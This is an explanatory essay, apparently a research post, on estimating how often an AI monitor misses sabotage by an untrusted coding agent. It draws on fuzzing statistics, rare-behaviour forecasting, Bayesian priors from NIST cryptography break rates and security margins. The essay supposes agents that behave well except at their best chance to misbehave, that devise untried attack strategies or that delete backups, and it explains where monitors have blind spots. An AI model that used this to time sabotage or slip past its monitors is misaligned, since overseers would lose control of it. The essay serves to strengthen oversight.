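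Forty findings is also a small sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that, for independent samples, the chance that the true probability exceeds its average value by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$. At a 5% chance of error, $\varepsilon$ is 27 percentage points for 40 findings and would be under 3 points for 4,000. The estimate adds its own error. The typical error is smaller than this worst case, but *A Natural Law of Succession* also warns that the estimate performs poorly on small samples.

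#### What software testers learned about the estimate

Software testers have used the estimate on a much larger scale. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to an ecologist's survey of insects in a rainforest. The ecologist catches a sample, counts the species that appear only once and uses that number to estimate how many insects belong to species nobody has caught.

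If the fuzzer has found no errors, counting errors gives a useless estimate of zero. Böhme therefore counts kinds of program behaviour, such as the path each input takes through the code, whether or not anything goes wrong. If an undiscovered error can appear only together with a new behaviour, the chance of seeing a new error is at most the chance of seeing a new behaviour.

A red team could do the same with attacks that the monitor caught. Suppose the monitor flagged all 3,000 attempts, and 60 of the strategies in them appeared just once. The chance that the next attempt uses an untried strategy is about 2%. For attacks from the same policy, the $3/n$ bound of 0.1% is tighter, and it also covers misses within familiar strategies. But the 2% is a reason for caution about an agent that chooses its own strategy, because the red team was still finding about one new strategy in every 50 attempts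 when it stopped.

Böhme tested his approach on six security-critical programs, using more than eight months of computing time in total, and found the estimates reasonably accurate. But many fuzzers are adaptive, meaning they learn from earlier inputs, so their chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later showed that the standard estimates were systematically and substantially too low for these fuzzers. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk looked acceptable might have needed to continue for orders of magnitude longer.

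The estimate can also be far too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input to a program enters a new part of the code and reaches over a thousand new pieces at once. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes $1021/100$, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one such piece. Three of the 100 inputs do, so their estimate is 3%. On real programs, their estimator's median error was a fifth of the standard estimator's.

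A human red team adapts even more than a fuzzer. After a success, testers tend to try variations on it, which produces many findings of the same kind and makes the estimate too low. If the company instead repairs each weakness as soon as testers report it, no kind can come up twice, so every kind is a singleton and the estimate is 100% however thorough the search was.

The estimate also depends on the categories. If the testers merged six of their eight singletons into larger groups, it would fall from 20% to 5% without any change in the monitor. The company should therefore set the categories before the test and keep the monitor unchanged until the test ends. It can also reserve some of the testers' time for attempts drawn from a fixed policy and calculate the estimate from those alone.

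### Extrapolate from frequent misses to rare ones

Engineers who design dams estimate the size of a once-in-500-years flood from a much shorter record of river levels. They assume that the largest floods on record follow a pattern that continues beyond the record. Rare failures of AI systems may be predictable in the same way.

Jones, Tong and colleagues tried this on language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A request that has produced only harmless replies may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one, which they call its *elicitation probability*. Much of the risk comes from the few requests where this probability is highest, and a deployment larger than the test will usually include requests with higher probabilities than any tested.

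Jones and colleagues found a pattern among these worst requests. If we write each probability as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks toward zero by about the same factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

For a monitor, suppose the red team prepares 1,000 tasks in which an agent could do harm, and repeats each attack thousands of times to measure the miss rate on that task. The tenth-worst task represents the worst in 100 and has a miss rate of 0.1%, or $10^{-3}$. The worst of all 1,000 has a miss rate of 1%, or $10^{-2}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, the worst in 10,000 tasks has a miss rate of $10^{-1.33}$, or about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 has one of $10^{-0.89}$, or about 13%. (This example uses only two points to keep the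 arithmetic simple.)

The 13% figure is relevant to an agent that does 100,000 tasks and can recognise its best opportunity to misbehave. The agent could behave well on every other task, so the average miss rate would greatly understate the risk.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method with four Anthropic models, on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance. They then made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 requests and compared them with the result for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes less computing than the probability of any harmful answer.

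The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict misuse at 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here, and they occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

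In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies and checked them for useful content. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when some request would get useful replies more than half the time. It also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, although a model's answers may differ from its behaviour in real work.

These results show that a test can find no failures even when failures would appear at a larger scale, but they don't justify treating 13% as a measured miss rate. A forecast from ten extreme values depends heavily on which tasks the test included, and the test may be too small to contain any of the worst ones. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model, which is the main worry with an untrusted agent.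 The method therefore accounts for an agent that picks the best opportunity among tasks like those tested, but not for one that invents a different kind of attack.

The measurements can also take many runs, with thousands needed to measure a miss rate of 0.1%. Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling* to measure rare harmful replies with fewer samples. They altered the model to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered version and then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model gives a particular harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

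This requires the probabilities that both versions assign to each reply, which a company can access for its own models. The altered version also has to produce the same kinds of harm as the original, or the estimate can miss some of them. The result applies only to one exact request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a red team that measures one wording of an attack very precisely may still know little about similar wordings.

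### Update a prior

The methods so far use only the test results. The earlier calculation about a possible blind spot started from a *prior*, the probability assigned, before anyone searches, to the monitor having a serious flaw.

With the same 50% prior, 50 out of 100 monitors would be flawed. If a good red team finds 80% of serious flaws, 10 of the 60 monitors that pass would still be flawed, or 17%. If a weaker team finds only 30%, 35 of the 85 that pass would be flawed, or 41%.

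In general, if the prior is $\pi$ and the search finds a flaw with probability $d$, the probability of a flaw after an unsuccessful search is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

If the two searches were independent, a second search with the same 80% chance of finding each flaw would find eight of the ten that remain. That would leave two flawed monitors among 52, or about 4%. If the second team only repeated the first team's ideas, the figure would stay at 17%. The true figure is probably between 4% and 17%, and the record of what each team tried is the best guide to where it falls in that range.

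The 80% needs evidence as well. The company could plant ten known flaws in copies of the monitor and see how many the red team finds. If the team finds eight, the estimate is 80%, but a team that finds only 49% of such flaws on average would still find at least eight one time in 20. At a 49% detection rate, the remaining risk is 34% instead of 17%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because they are limited to flaws that someone has already thought of.

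The prior is harder to justify, and people with different priors can draw very different conclusions from the same clean test. Someone who started at 10% would be at about 2% after the good search, while someone who started at 90% would still be at 64%. A better prior would come from a record of how many similar systems turned out to have serious flaws, such as the one cryptographers have.

### How often new cryptosystems fail

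In 2017, NIST posted 69 complete submissions to its competition for encryption and signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts the submissions that researchers had broken by 1 November 2023 in three groups: all 69, the 48 that were still unbroken at the end of the first round, and the 28 that NIST chose for the second round in January 2019.

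| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

(NIST's own list had 26 names, because some teams had merged their submissions. Bernstein traced these back to the originals and left out two redesigned schemes, which he treated as new.)

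He counts a submission as broken if a published attack makes its smallest proposed version easier to break than AES-128, the minimum security NIST required. The attack must defeat a security property the designers claimed. Software bugs and attacks on later versions don't count. If the literature doesn't make clear whether an attack is easier than breaking AES-128, he counts the submission as unbroken.

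The breaks range in severity from EMBLEM, which Bernstein judged to be 7 bits short of the target, to WalnutDSA, whose signatures attackers could forge in under a second. For 20 of the 33 broken submissions, the attack was fast enough to carry out. These percentages are best read as minimums, because they include only known attacks. Bernstein calls them "currently-known-failure rates" and repeatedly warns that the true rates could be much higher.

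He compared them with the hopeful assumption that at least 90% of schemes would be secure after each stage of selection, and all three groups fell far short. He had earlier estimated that about a third of the 15 submissions to the AES competition were broken within 12 months, so the problem isn't limited to quantum-resistant schemes.

#### Why did NIST's choices fail more often?

Surprisingly, the schemes NIST chose did worse than the larger group of unbroken ones. NIST had chosen ten of the 12 submissions that were broken after the first round. Only two of the 20 unbroken submissions it passed over have since been broken.

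Bernstein proposes two explanations, which could both be true. NIST may have cared more about speed than security, and faster schemes may be less secure. Or cryptanalysts may have concentrated on the schemes NIST chose, so that flaws in the others have gone unnoticed. If the second explanation is the main one, the 10% failure rate among the schemes NIST rejected is low mostly because cryptanalysts have put less effort into breaking them.

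He calculates that a random choice would have had less than a 1% chance of producing results like NIST's. The calculation assumes the failures were independent, but he warns that they were not. All four of the chosen schemes based on rank-metric codes fell to the same line of attack. So did two closely related schemes, LEDAkem and LEDApkc.

Of the 48 schemes, 12 failed (25%), including ten of the 28 that NIST chose (36%). A random choice of 28 would include at least ten failures about 4% of the time. As a rough check on the effect of correlated failures, we can count the four rank-based schemes as one and the two LEDA schemes as one. NIST then chose 24 of 44 schemes, including six of the eight failures, and a random choice would do at least that badly about 19% of the time. The difference between 25% and 36% is therefore weak evidence that NIST chose badly. The high overall failure rates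 are more convincing, although correlated failures make them less precise too.

### Do these rates apply to monitors?

These percentages could serve as priors in the calculation above. The closest published record for machine learning is probably Athalye and colleagues' retest of nine image-classifier defences, in which seven failed completely or partly. The next table gives the chance, under each record's prior, that a serious flaw remains after a search finds nothing.

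| Source of the prior | Prior | After a search that finds 80% of flaws | After a search that finds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions unbroken after the first round | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| Submissions chosen by NIST | 36% | 10% | 28% |
| All first-round submissions | 48% | 15% | 39% |
| Image-classifier defences | 78% | 41% | 71% |

With the same clean test, the estimate ranges from 6% to 41% or from 19% to 71%. A better red team can lower all the figures but can't determine which row is right.

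A new monitor that only its designers have tested is most like one of the 69 original submissions, while one that has survived a year of attacks by outsiders is more like one of the 48. Most monitors today are probably closer to the first group, because companies test them privately and few outsiders have had a chance to attack them.

The most basic reason not to apply these numbers directly to monitors is that "broken" has no agreed meaning for a monitor. NIST set a minimum amount of computation that an attack should require, and a scheme was broken if an attack needed less. Every monitor misses some attacks, so the share that count as "broken" depends on how many misses evaluators allow, and a strict enough limit would make every monitor count as broken.

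Monitors also change faster than cryptosystems. A cryptosystem's specification stays fixed while people attack it for years, so an attack found in 2022 counts against a scheme from 2017. A company may replace its monitor several times a year, and each new version may lack some of the old flaws but have new ones. The agents that a monitor has to catch also keep getting better, so its miss rate can rise even if the monitor stays the same.

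The 69 submissions came from many teams and used several different kinds of mathematics, but a handful of AI companies build most of the important monitors, often from their own models. If ten monitors share the same underlying model, a single discovery could break them all, as happened with the four rank-based schemes. A record of ten such monitors would therefore contain less information than a record of ten independent ones.

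The image-classifier record involves technology closer to AI monitors, but it covers only nine defences from one conference, and those had to withstand tiny changes to pictures rather than sabotage hidden in ordinary work. A prior near 50% for a new monitor seems reasonable, but it is a judgement informed by these records, not a measured rate.

### What a register of monitor tests would need

A better prior would require a record like Bernstein's, but of monitors instead of cryptosystems. Evaluators have published individual miss rates, but those don't show how often a monitor that passed its first tests later turned out to have a serious weakness.

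Bernstein's method suggests how to build such a register. He used a well-known set of submissions that somebody else had defined years earlier, so he couldn't leave out inconvenient cases. Companies would likewise have to register each monitor before its red team starts work. If they could wait for the results before deciding whether to register, monitors with bad results would be missing and the failure rate would look too low.

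Each entry would need at least:

- the exact version of the monitor, its threshold and the model it was built from
- the harms it should catch, the highest acceptable miss rate and the false-alarm rate at which the miss rate applies
- every search, including unsuccessful ones, with the effort and access of the red team
- the date and cause of each confirmed failure, and whether the same attack works on other monitors in the register
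- the results of later searches, including those made after the company stopped using that version

People can measure how often selected schemes fail only if they keep attacking them after selection. Bernstein points out that any process that rejects broken schemes has a perfect record at the moment of selection, because it keeps only schemes that nobody has broken yet. He avoided studying NIST's later rounds partly for this reason and partly because they contained too few schemes. HAWK reached the third round of another NIST competition and would have counted as a success until this July, when it was broken.

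A useful register also has to be fairly large. If four monitors out of ten failed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 12% to 74%, which hardly narrows the prior. With 33 failures out of 69, it runs from about 36% to 60%, assuming independent failures. Collecting that many monitors would take years, so the early entries would be more useful for comparing kinds of failure than for calculating a rate.

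Somebody would also have to check the entries. Bernstein put all his data in a single file, with one line for each submission, and produced his tables from it with a short program. He then compared his list of first-round breaks with another published list and traced all 14 disagreements to differences in scope or to mistakes in the other list or its sources. Careful people can evidently disagree about whether a cryptosystem is broken, and such disagreements would be more common for monitors, where even the definition of a break is unsettled.

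### Before anyone accepts the remaining risk

An estimate doesn't by itself show that a risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes what safety engineers do before anyone accepts a risk. They identify what could go wrong and try to eliminate the hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe. They document every step. The *risk owner*, the person or organisation responsible for the risk, then decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it.

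One hazard is that the coding agent deletes the company's backups. The company could eliminate this hazard by giving the agent no access to them. It probably can't cut off access to the training code, because editing that code is the agent's job, but it can reduce the risk, for instance by holding changes for a day or restricting which parts the agent may edit. The monitor's miss rate becomes the main issue only after these steps. A company that starts with the miss rate may put a lot of effort into measuring a risk that it could have easily removed.

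Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for advanced AI, including the version by Clymer and colleagues, for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They don't think finding no problems at that point is enough for a developer to call a system safe. Aircraft engineers test engines before release, but the case that an aircraft is safe also depends on decisions they made throughout its design. By this standard, a clean red-team result would be one piece of evidence among several, however good the estimate based on it. The developer would also have to explain how it built the monitor, what it changed in response to earlier findings and how it will watch for problems later.

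British regulators commonly require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (*ALARP*). A company may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which is a stricter test than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a serious act of sabotage would cost $50 million, and a second review of the agent's changes would cut the annual chance of it from 2% to 1%. The review would save an average of $500,000 a year. If it costs $600,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary comparison, but under ALARP the company should still pay for it because the cost isn't grossly disproportionate. If it costs $20 million a year, the company has a good case for refusing.

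The calculation fails for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues note that if an AI system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but it helps only in part, because anyone judging whether a cost is disproportionate still has to put some value on the harm avoided. For a catastrophe, people disagree far more about that value than about the monitor's miss rate.

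The risk owner should therefore see the assumptions along with the estimate. Suppose the owner would let the agent continue if the chance of a serious flaw were below 20%. After the search that finds 80% of flaws, the owner would let it continue under every prior from the cryptographic record, but not under the one from image classifiers. After the search that finds 30%, the decision depends even on whether the prior is 25% or 36%, so the owner has a reason to commission a better search before deciding, or to restrict the agent in the meantime.

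## Set a margin and an expiry date

A risk owner who lets the agent continue relies on an estimate for one monitor, tested on one date. The estimate may be too low, and even an accurate one will go out of date. Cryptographers guard against both problems with a *security margin*, the gap between the strongest version of a system known to be breakable and the version in use.

### AES with fewer rounds

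Attacks on all ten rounds of AES-128 make almost no progress, so their failure gives little idea of how close anyone has come to breaking the cipher. Cryptanalysts therefore remove rounds until an attack works, which Green describes on Cryptography Engineering as standard practice.

*Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019) lists attacks on five and six rounds. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) describes attacks on eight and ten. This year, Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* made the best seven-round attack faster but didn't reduce the data it needs. The last column of the table assumes the same imaginary machine as before, which does a billion billion operations a second.

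| Rounds | Steps, or chosen inputs if there are more of them | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2^{16.5}$ | Less than a trillionth of a second |
| 6 | $2^{44}$ | 18 microseconds |
| 7 | $2^{105}$ | 1.3 million years |
| 8 | $2^{125.3}$ | 1.7 trillion years |
| 10 | $2^{126.2}$ | 3 trillion years |

AES-128 has a margin of four rounds against practical attacks and three against attacks that are much faster than trying every key. Cryptanalysts had attacks on seven rounds by the early 2000s. They have since made those attacks more efficient, but their attacks on eight rounds are barely faster than trying every key.

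### Why the ten-round attack changes nothing in use

The attack in the last row of the table still tests every key, even though it covers the whole cipher and so seems to reduce the margin to zero. It saves work by arranging the keys in square groups, for instance 256 rows of 256. After doing the computation for one key, an attacker can reuse much of it for the other keys in the group and redo only the parts that differ.

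This cuts the work from $2^{128}$ steps to about $2^{126.2}$, a factor of 3.5. On the imaginary machine, the search would take three trillion years instead of eleven trillion. The attacker would also have to get the victim to decrypt $2^{88}$ chosen blocks. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that their attacks don't threaten the practical use of AES in any way.

Aumasson proposes four labels for interpreting such results. A cipher is *analysed* if an attack exploits its structure but does no better than a generic one, and *attacked* if the attack does better but remains impossible in practice. It is *wounded* if modest improvements could make the attack practical, and *broken* if someone could carry it out now or soon. AES-128 counts as attacked, a label that requires no action. A wounded cipher may need replacing, and a broken one does.

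### Are the margins too large?

Aumasson thinks many margins are larger than the evidence requires. Designers sensibly start with plenty of rounds, because someone might break their cipher soon after they enter it in a competition. But once a cipher becomes a standard, nobody removes the rounds that turn out to be unnecessary. The designers of the hash function SHA-3 even increased its rounds from 18 to 24 because of an attack that would take $2^{1024}$ steps.

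He proposed 9 rounds instead of 10 for AES-128, 10 instead of 24 for SHA-3, and 8 instead of 20 for ChaCha, a cipher that protects much web traffic. These changes would make the algorithms about 1.1, 2.4 and 2.5 times as fast, respectively. Bruce Schneier had suggested increasing AES-128 to 16 rounds.

Part of Aumasson's case is that even a large improvement in attacks would leave users safe. An early version of the paper described a $2^{100}$-step attack on AES-128, run on ten billion processors that each try ten billion keys a second. It stated that the attack would take more than twelve thousand years to reach a one-in-a-million chance of success. The right answer is about twelve thousand seconds, or roughly three and a half hours, and Aumasson corrected the calculation error in 2021. A one-in-a-million chance is still a small threat, but the example is much less reassuring than it first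 appeared.

Aumasson (2025), in *6 years after too much crypto*, checked his proposals and judged that all of them were still sound. No published attack on any of the reduced versions worried him. But the best attack on ChaCha with seven rounds, one fewer than he recommends, now took $2^{148}$ steps, down from $2^{238}$. He points out that this attack is still impossible to carry out, partly because it needs about $2^{126}$ blocks of data. Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, considers eight rounds too risky.

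Both positions are reasonable, and the choice depends on how much the margin slows the cipher. Aumasson concedes that AES is already so fast in hardware that removing a round brings no meaningful gain, so there is little reason to give up the protection. With ChaCha the speedup is substantial, but six years is a short test for a cipher that may have to keep secrets for decades. In *Too Much Crypto explained*, which an AI model drafted and Aumasson edited, he accepts that margins are valuable and asks people to justify adding more. A company with a new monitor can easily justify a larger margin, because it has no long record of failed attacks to suggest that the margin is excessive.

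### SIKE's sudden failure

This kind of margin is most useful when attacks improve gradually, as they did against SHA-1. But SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, failed all at once. It was based on SIDH, a protocol David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. In *The Case for SIKE*, Costello warned of his own "strong partisan bias", then made "A decade unscathed" the first of his ten topics. He also quoted Daniel Apon of NIST, who liked the scheme but thought the underlying problem was relatively new and asked, "Who knows here?"

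NIST moved SIKE to the fourth round of its competition on 5 July 2022. By the end of the month, Castryck and Decru had broken SIKE's smallest proposed version in 62 minutes on a single processor core (*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*). Sutherland (2022) noted in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the same program could solve a $50,000 Microsoft challenge in under five minutes.

In SIDH, each party starts from a public elliptic curve, takes a secret series of steps to another curve, and publishes that second curve. Finding the steps from the two curves alone still appears to be hard. But each party also publishes where its steps take certain points on the starting curve, because the other party needs this information to compute the shared key.

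Castryck and Decru use these extra points and a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani to check a guess about a small part of the route. They glue two curves together into a more complicated surface and follow a chain of computations. If the guess is right, the surface splits back into two curves at the end, which almost never happens with a wrong guess. An attacker can therefore recover the secret one or two digits at a time. In the smallest version, the secret has 137 base-three digits, and the basic attack needs roughly 300 tests.

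SIKE's designers had also proposed larger versions with more security. The best generic attack takes time roughly proportional to the fourth root of a large prime in the design, so the largest version should have taken about $2^{79}$ times as long to break as the smallest. Castryck and Decru broke it in 20 hours and 37 minutes, only 20 times as long as they needed for the smallest. The margin against the generic attack gave almost no protection against theirs.

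### What could have warned people?

Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, said in an article carried by StatNano (2022) that serious attacks usually come soon after a scheme is proposed, build up over time, or weaken the scheme without fully breaking it. He saw none of these patterns with SIKE.

There were weaker signs. In a later talk, Castryck and Decru (2023) listed earlier attacks that exploited the extra points, some on SIDH with unbalanced parameters and others on users who kept the same key for many exchanges. These attacks didn't break SIKE, but they showed that the points revealed something useful. Kani's theorem was also 25 years old, which suggests that few people had searched with the right mathematics in mind. Just before posting their paper, Castryck and Decru learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were pursuing related ideas.

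All this is easier to see in hindsight. Many schemes survive attacks on their variants, so rejecting every scheme with an attacked variant would rule out some good ones. It is more practical to examine any information a system reveals beyond what its underlying hard problem requires. For a monitor, the company can list everything the agent learns about the monitor's verdicts and check that the red team had the same information.

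Algebraic structure may also be a warning sign. Symmetric ciphers such as AES are deliberately messy, and Green doubts that more intelligence alone will untangle them. A public-key scheme can't be messy in this way, because the owner of the private key needs a convenient way to undo the computation. Someone else may use the same structure to find another way to undo it, and Green thinks too few people have looked for one.

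SIKE fits this explanation, and so does HAWK, where one overlooked symmetry roughly halved the number of bits of security. But RSA and elliptic curves also have plenty of structure, and decades of attacks without quantum computers have not suddenly broken them. AES has some structure too, and the 2026 attack on seven rounds exploits the neat algebra of one of its components, but it gained only a factor of a few hundred. Structure seems to be a better guide to how bad a break could be than to how likely one is, though a handful of cases isn't enough to establish this.

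People who watch for sudden failures also have to deal with false alarms. A 2026 paper claimed a quantum algorithm for a problem closely connected to lattice cryptography. After others refuted the claim, fprox updated the title of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* with "No!"

Monitors have no such algebra, but they could still fail suddenly, as some image-classifier defences did when Athalye and colleagues retested them.

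### When a claim keeps getting narrower

An argument about lattices shows how a security margin can shrink while the official claim stays reassuring. ML-KEM, formerly called Kyber, is NIST's new standard for agreeing on secret keys, and it should resist quantum computers. In June 2026, during a vote on whether an internet standards body should endorse using ML-KEM alone, a supporter wrote that no known cryptanalysis exploiting its "module" structure does better than generic lattice attacks. Bernstein's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, critiques that sentence in detail.

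He argues that nearly every qualification excludes a known problem:

- "Cryptanalysis" leaves out faults in software, although the reference code for Kyber needed three rounds of emergency patches against attacks that measure how long it takes to run.
- The reference to module structure leaves out gaps between a scheme and its proof. Bernstein had used such a gap against another lattice scheme, FrodoKEM. After $2^{40}$ messages to one key, a large attack that is feasible today could decrypt one of them.
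- The sentence covered only modules of rank two or more. This leaves out the more symmetrical lattices of rank one, where researchers have found a fast quantum attack on a famous encryption system from 2009.
- The comparison with generic attacks leaves out improvements to the generic attacks themselves.

The last omission may be the most important for a margin. In 2010, researchers proposed lattices of dimension 256 and estimated that an attack would take about $2^{150}$ operations. Many later papers each lowered that estimate by a few bits, and Bernstein writes that together they leave dimension 256 far below that level of security. Further improvements to the attacks appeared in October and December 2025. A paper from February 2026 claims to save a few bits by exploiting the module structure. If that is correct, the supporter's sentence is false as written.

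The supporter's position is stronger than Bernstein allows. Precise claims are easier to test than vague ones, and a claim should change when someone refutes part of it. An attack on ML-KEM would also still be far from feasible after the loss of a few bits of security. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the new attacks of July 2026 didn't affect ML-KEM. The supporter also cited a theorem that relates the average difficulty of lattice problems to their worst-case difficulty, though both sides agree that it doesn't apply to the key sizes in use. Bernstein was campaigning in the vote, so his essay isn't a neutral survey.

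Bernstein (2025) had already answered the point about practicality in an earlier mailing-list message. He compared ignoring attacks because nobody can yet demonstrate them to ignoring quantum computers because they haven't yet broken anything real. He is surely right that the trend in attacks matters, as well as how far they are from being practical now. A small loss of bits of security doesn't show that ML-KEM is unsafe, but a series of losses is a reason to expect more.

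The same thing could easily happen to a claim about a monitor. Suppose a company claims in January that its monitor misses at most 12% of harmful actions. In June it adds "in sessions shorter than an hour", and in September "in the five main programming languages". The figure is still 12%, but the claim may now cover only 60% of the agent's work. The company should publish the old versions next to the current one, with the share of work each covers.

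### Weaken the monitor on purpose

A company can handicap its monitor much as cryptanalysts remove rounds from a cipher. It can show the monitor less of what happened before each action, build it from a smaller model, assign fewer reviewers or test it against a stronger attacker. It then increases the handicap until the miss rate crosses a limit chosen in advance. The red team should get the same number of hours at every step and be free to change its attacks.

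The invented company's agents perform a million actions a day. Its reviewers read 200 alerts a day, and its monitor misses 12% of attacks. Suppose the company sets the limit at 20%. In the next table, the figures for reviewers and attackers come from the earlier bell-curve model, and those for context and model size are invented.

| Handicap | Normal setting | Where the miss rate reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|
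| Fewer reviewers | 200 alerts read a day | 50 alerts a day |
| Less context | 40 earlier actions | Between 5 and 10 earlier actions |
| Smaller model | Large | Between medium and small |
| Stronger attacker | The average attack scores 1.19 standard deviations above the threshold | 0.84 above the threshold |

The company could lose three quarters of its reviewers before crossing the limit, but it would also cross the limit if the red team's attacks scored just 0.35 standard deviations lower. Reporting only the first result would make the margin seem much larger than the second suggests. The company should choose its handicaps before testing and report the results for all of them.

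It also needs enough attacks to tell the settings apart. Suppose the monitor misses 16% of attacks when it reads ten earlier actions and 24% when it reads five. With 500 attacks at each setting, the 95% ranges are about 13–19% and 20–28%, so the limit lies between the two. With 100 attacks, each range would extend seven or eight percentage points either way, and both would include 20%.

The test is most useful for comparing releases. Suppose a more capable agent's attacks score 0.2 standard deviations lower on average. The miss rate at the normal setting rises from 12% to 16%, which is still within the limit. But the company now needs to read roughly 110 alerts a day to stay within the limit, up from 50. A pass or fail result wouldn't show that it has lost much of its spare capacity.

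### Why this is weaker evidence than removing rounds

Seven-round AES is ten-round AES with three rounds removed. Each extra round repeats a step that has already made known attacks harder, so there is some reason to expect the next one to do the same. Nobody knows of a setting that steadily increases a monitor's strength in this way. A monitor that does better when shown 40 earlier actions than 20 might do worse with 80, because the important action is harder to notice among them. A smaller model differs from a larger one in its training as well as its size, so it isn't just the larger monitor with something removed.

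Even in cryptography, a dial measures the margin only against attacks that it slows down. Some attacks on badly designed ciphers don't depend on the number of rounds, and SIKE's larger primes barely slowed Castryck and Decru's attack. Likewise, if the monitor always misjudges a certain kind of action, it will miss that action whether it raises 50 alerts a day or 200. The handicap test could therefore show a comfortable margin without detecting the blind spot.

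Adding a second monitor doesn't reliably increase the margin either, because the two may share errors. Suppose the company splits its 200 alerts equally between two monitors of the same quality. In the bell-curve model, each misses 15.6% of attacks. If their errors are independent, only 2.4% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks but raise different false alarms, 15.6% get past both, which is worse than the 12% that get past one monitor with all 200 alerts.

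The handicap results therefore can't justify a claim such as "this monitor could withstand an agent twice as capable", but they do show which changes would use up the margin fastest. The company can then watch for those changes between tests.

### When a result expires

AES has been a fixed standard since 2001, so each year of failed attacks adds to the evidence about the same ten rounds. But a red team's report on last year's monitor may be of little use now, even if the red team did excellent work, because the monitor, the agent and the agent's tasks may all have changed.

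A company could schedule a retest whenever any of the following happens:

- It changes the monitor's model, instructions, context or threshold.
- It trains the agent further, replaces it or gives it new tools.
- It gives the agent access to another system or a new kind of work.
- The number of reviewers, their procedures or their response times change.
- The volume of alerts changes without an obvious reason.
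- Someone finds a serious weakness in a monitor built from the same model.
- A more capable red team or a new method of attack becomes available.

A full test after every small update would be expensive, so the company can first repeat a sample of its old attacks. If the monitor now misses many more of them, the earlier result has expired. If it does as well as before, the result may still hold, but this is weaker evidence because the update may have opened up new ways to attack. The company should therefore also spend a few hours trying new attacks.

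The margin can help determine how long to rely on these shorter checks. Suppose the agent gets a small update every month, and each one lowers the average attack score by about 0.1 standard deviations. The company has a margin of 0.35 standard deviations, so the miss rate would stay under 20% for three months and exceed 20% in the fourth. The result should expire after three months, or sooner if a larger change occurs.

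The result also needs an expiry date, even if the company changes nothing, because attackers can get better in the meantime. People learned how to attack HAWK between May and July 2026, although its specification hadn't become weaker. Expiry should have a consequence, such as the agent losing access to the training code until someone renews the result. Otherwise a busy company may keep using the old figure.

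### Be ready to replace it

An expiry date doesn't protect against a sudden break the day after a successful test. The damage then depends partly on how quickly the company can replace the monitor. Cryptographers call the ability to replace an algorithm quickly *crypto-agility*. Without it, systems can keep using a weak algorithm for years, as many did with SHA-1 after NIST deprecated it.

*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, written by a consultant, says that most clients would need years rather than weeks to change a cryptographic setting throughout their systems, and that some hardware could never be changed. It recommends making an inventory of every algorithm in use, setting policy in one place, keeping the choice of algorithm separate from the rest of the software and practising replacing it. It also recommends giving the work its own budget and putting someone in charge.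 A consultant has an interest in recommending such projects, as does Keyfactor, a security vendor that makes a similar case. But the advice is plausible, because nobody can replace an algorithm quickly if they don't know where they use it.

A company can prepare its monitors in the same way. It needs a list of every place where an agent works under a given monitor, and a way to replace that monitor everywhere at once. It also needs a spare that a red team has already tested, preferably one built from a different model, because an untested replacement might be worse than the broken monitor. If no good spare exists, the company should be able to return to an earlier agent with a valid test result or cut the current agent's permissions within minutes.

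Flexibility also creates risks. When two computers support both a strong cipher and a weak one, an attacker can sometimes trick them into using the weak one. The agent should therefore have no influence over which monitor is active, and the company should remove monitors it no longer trusts.

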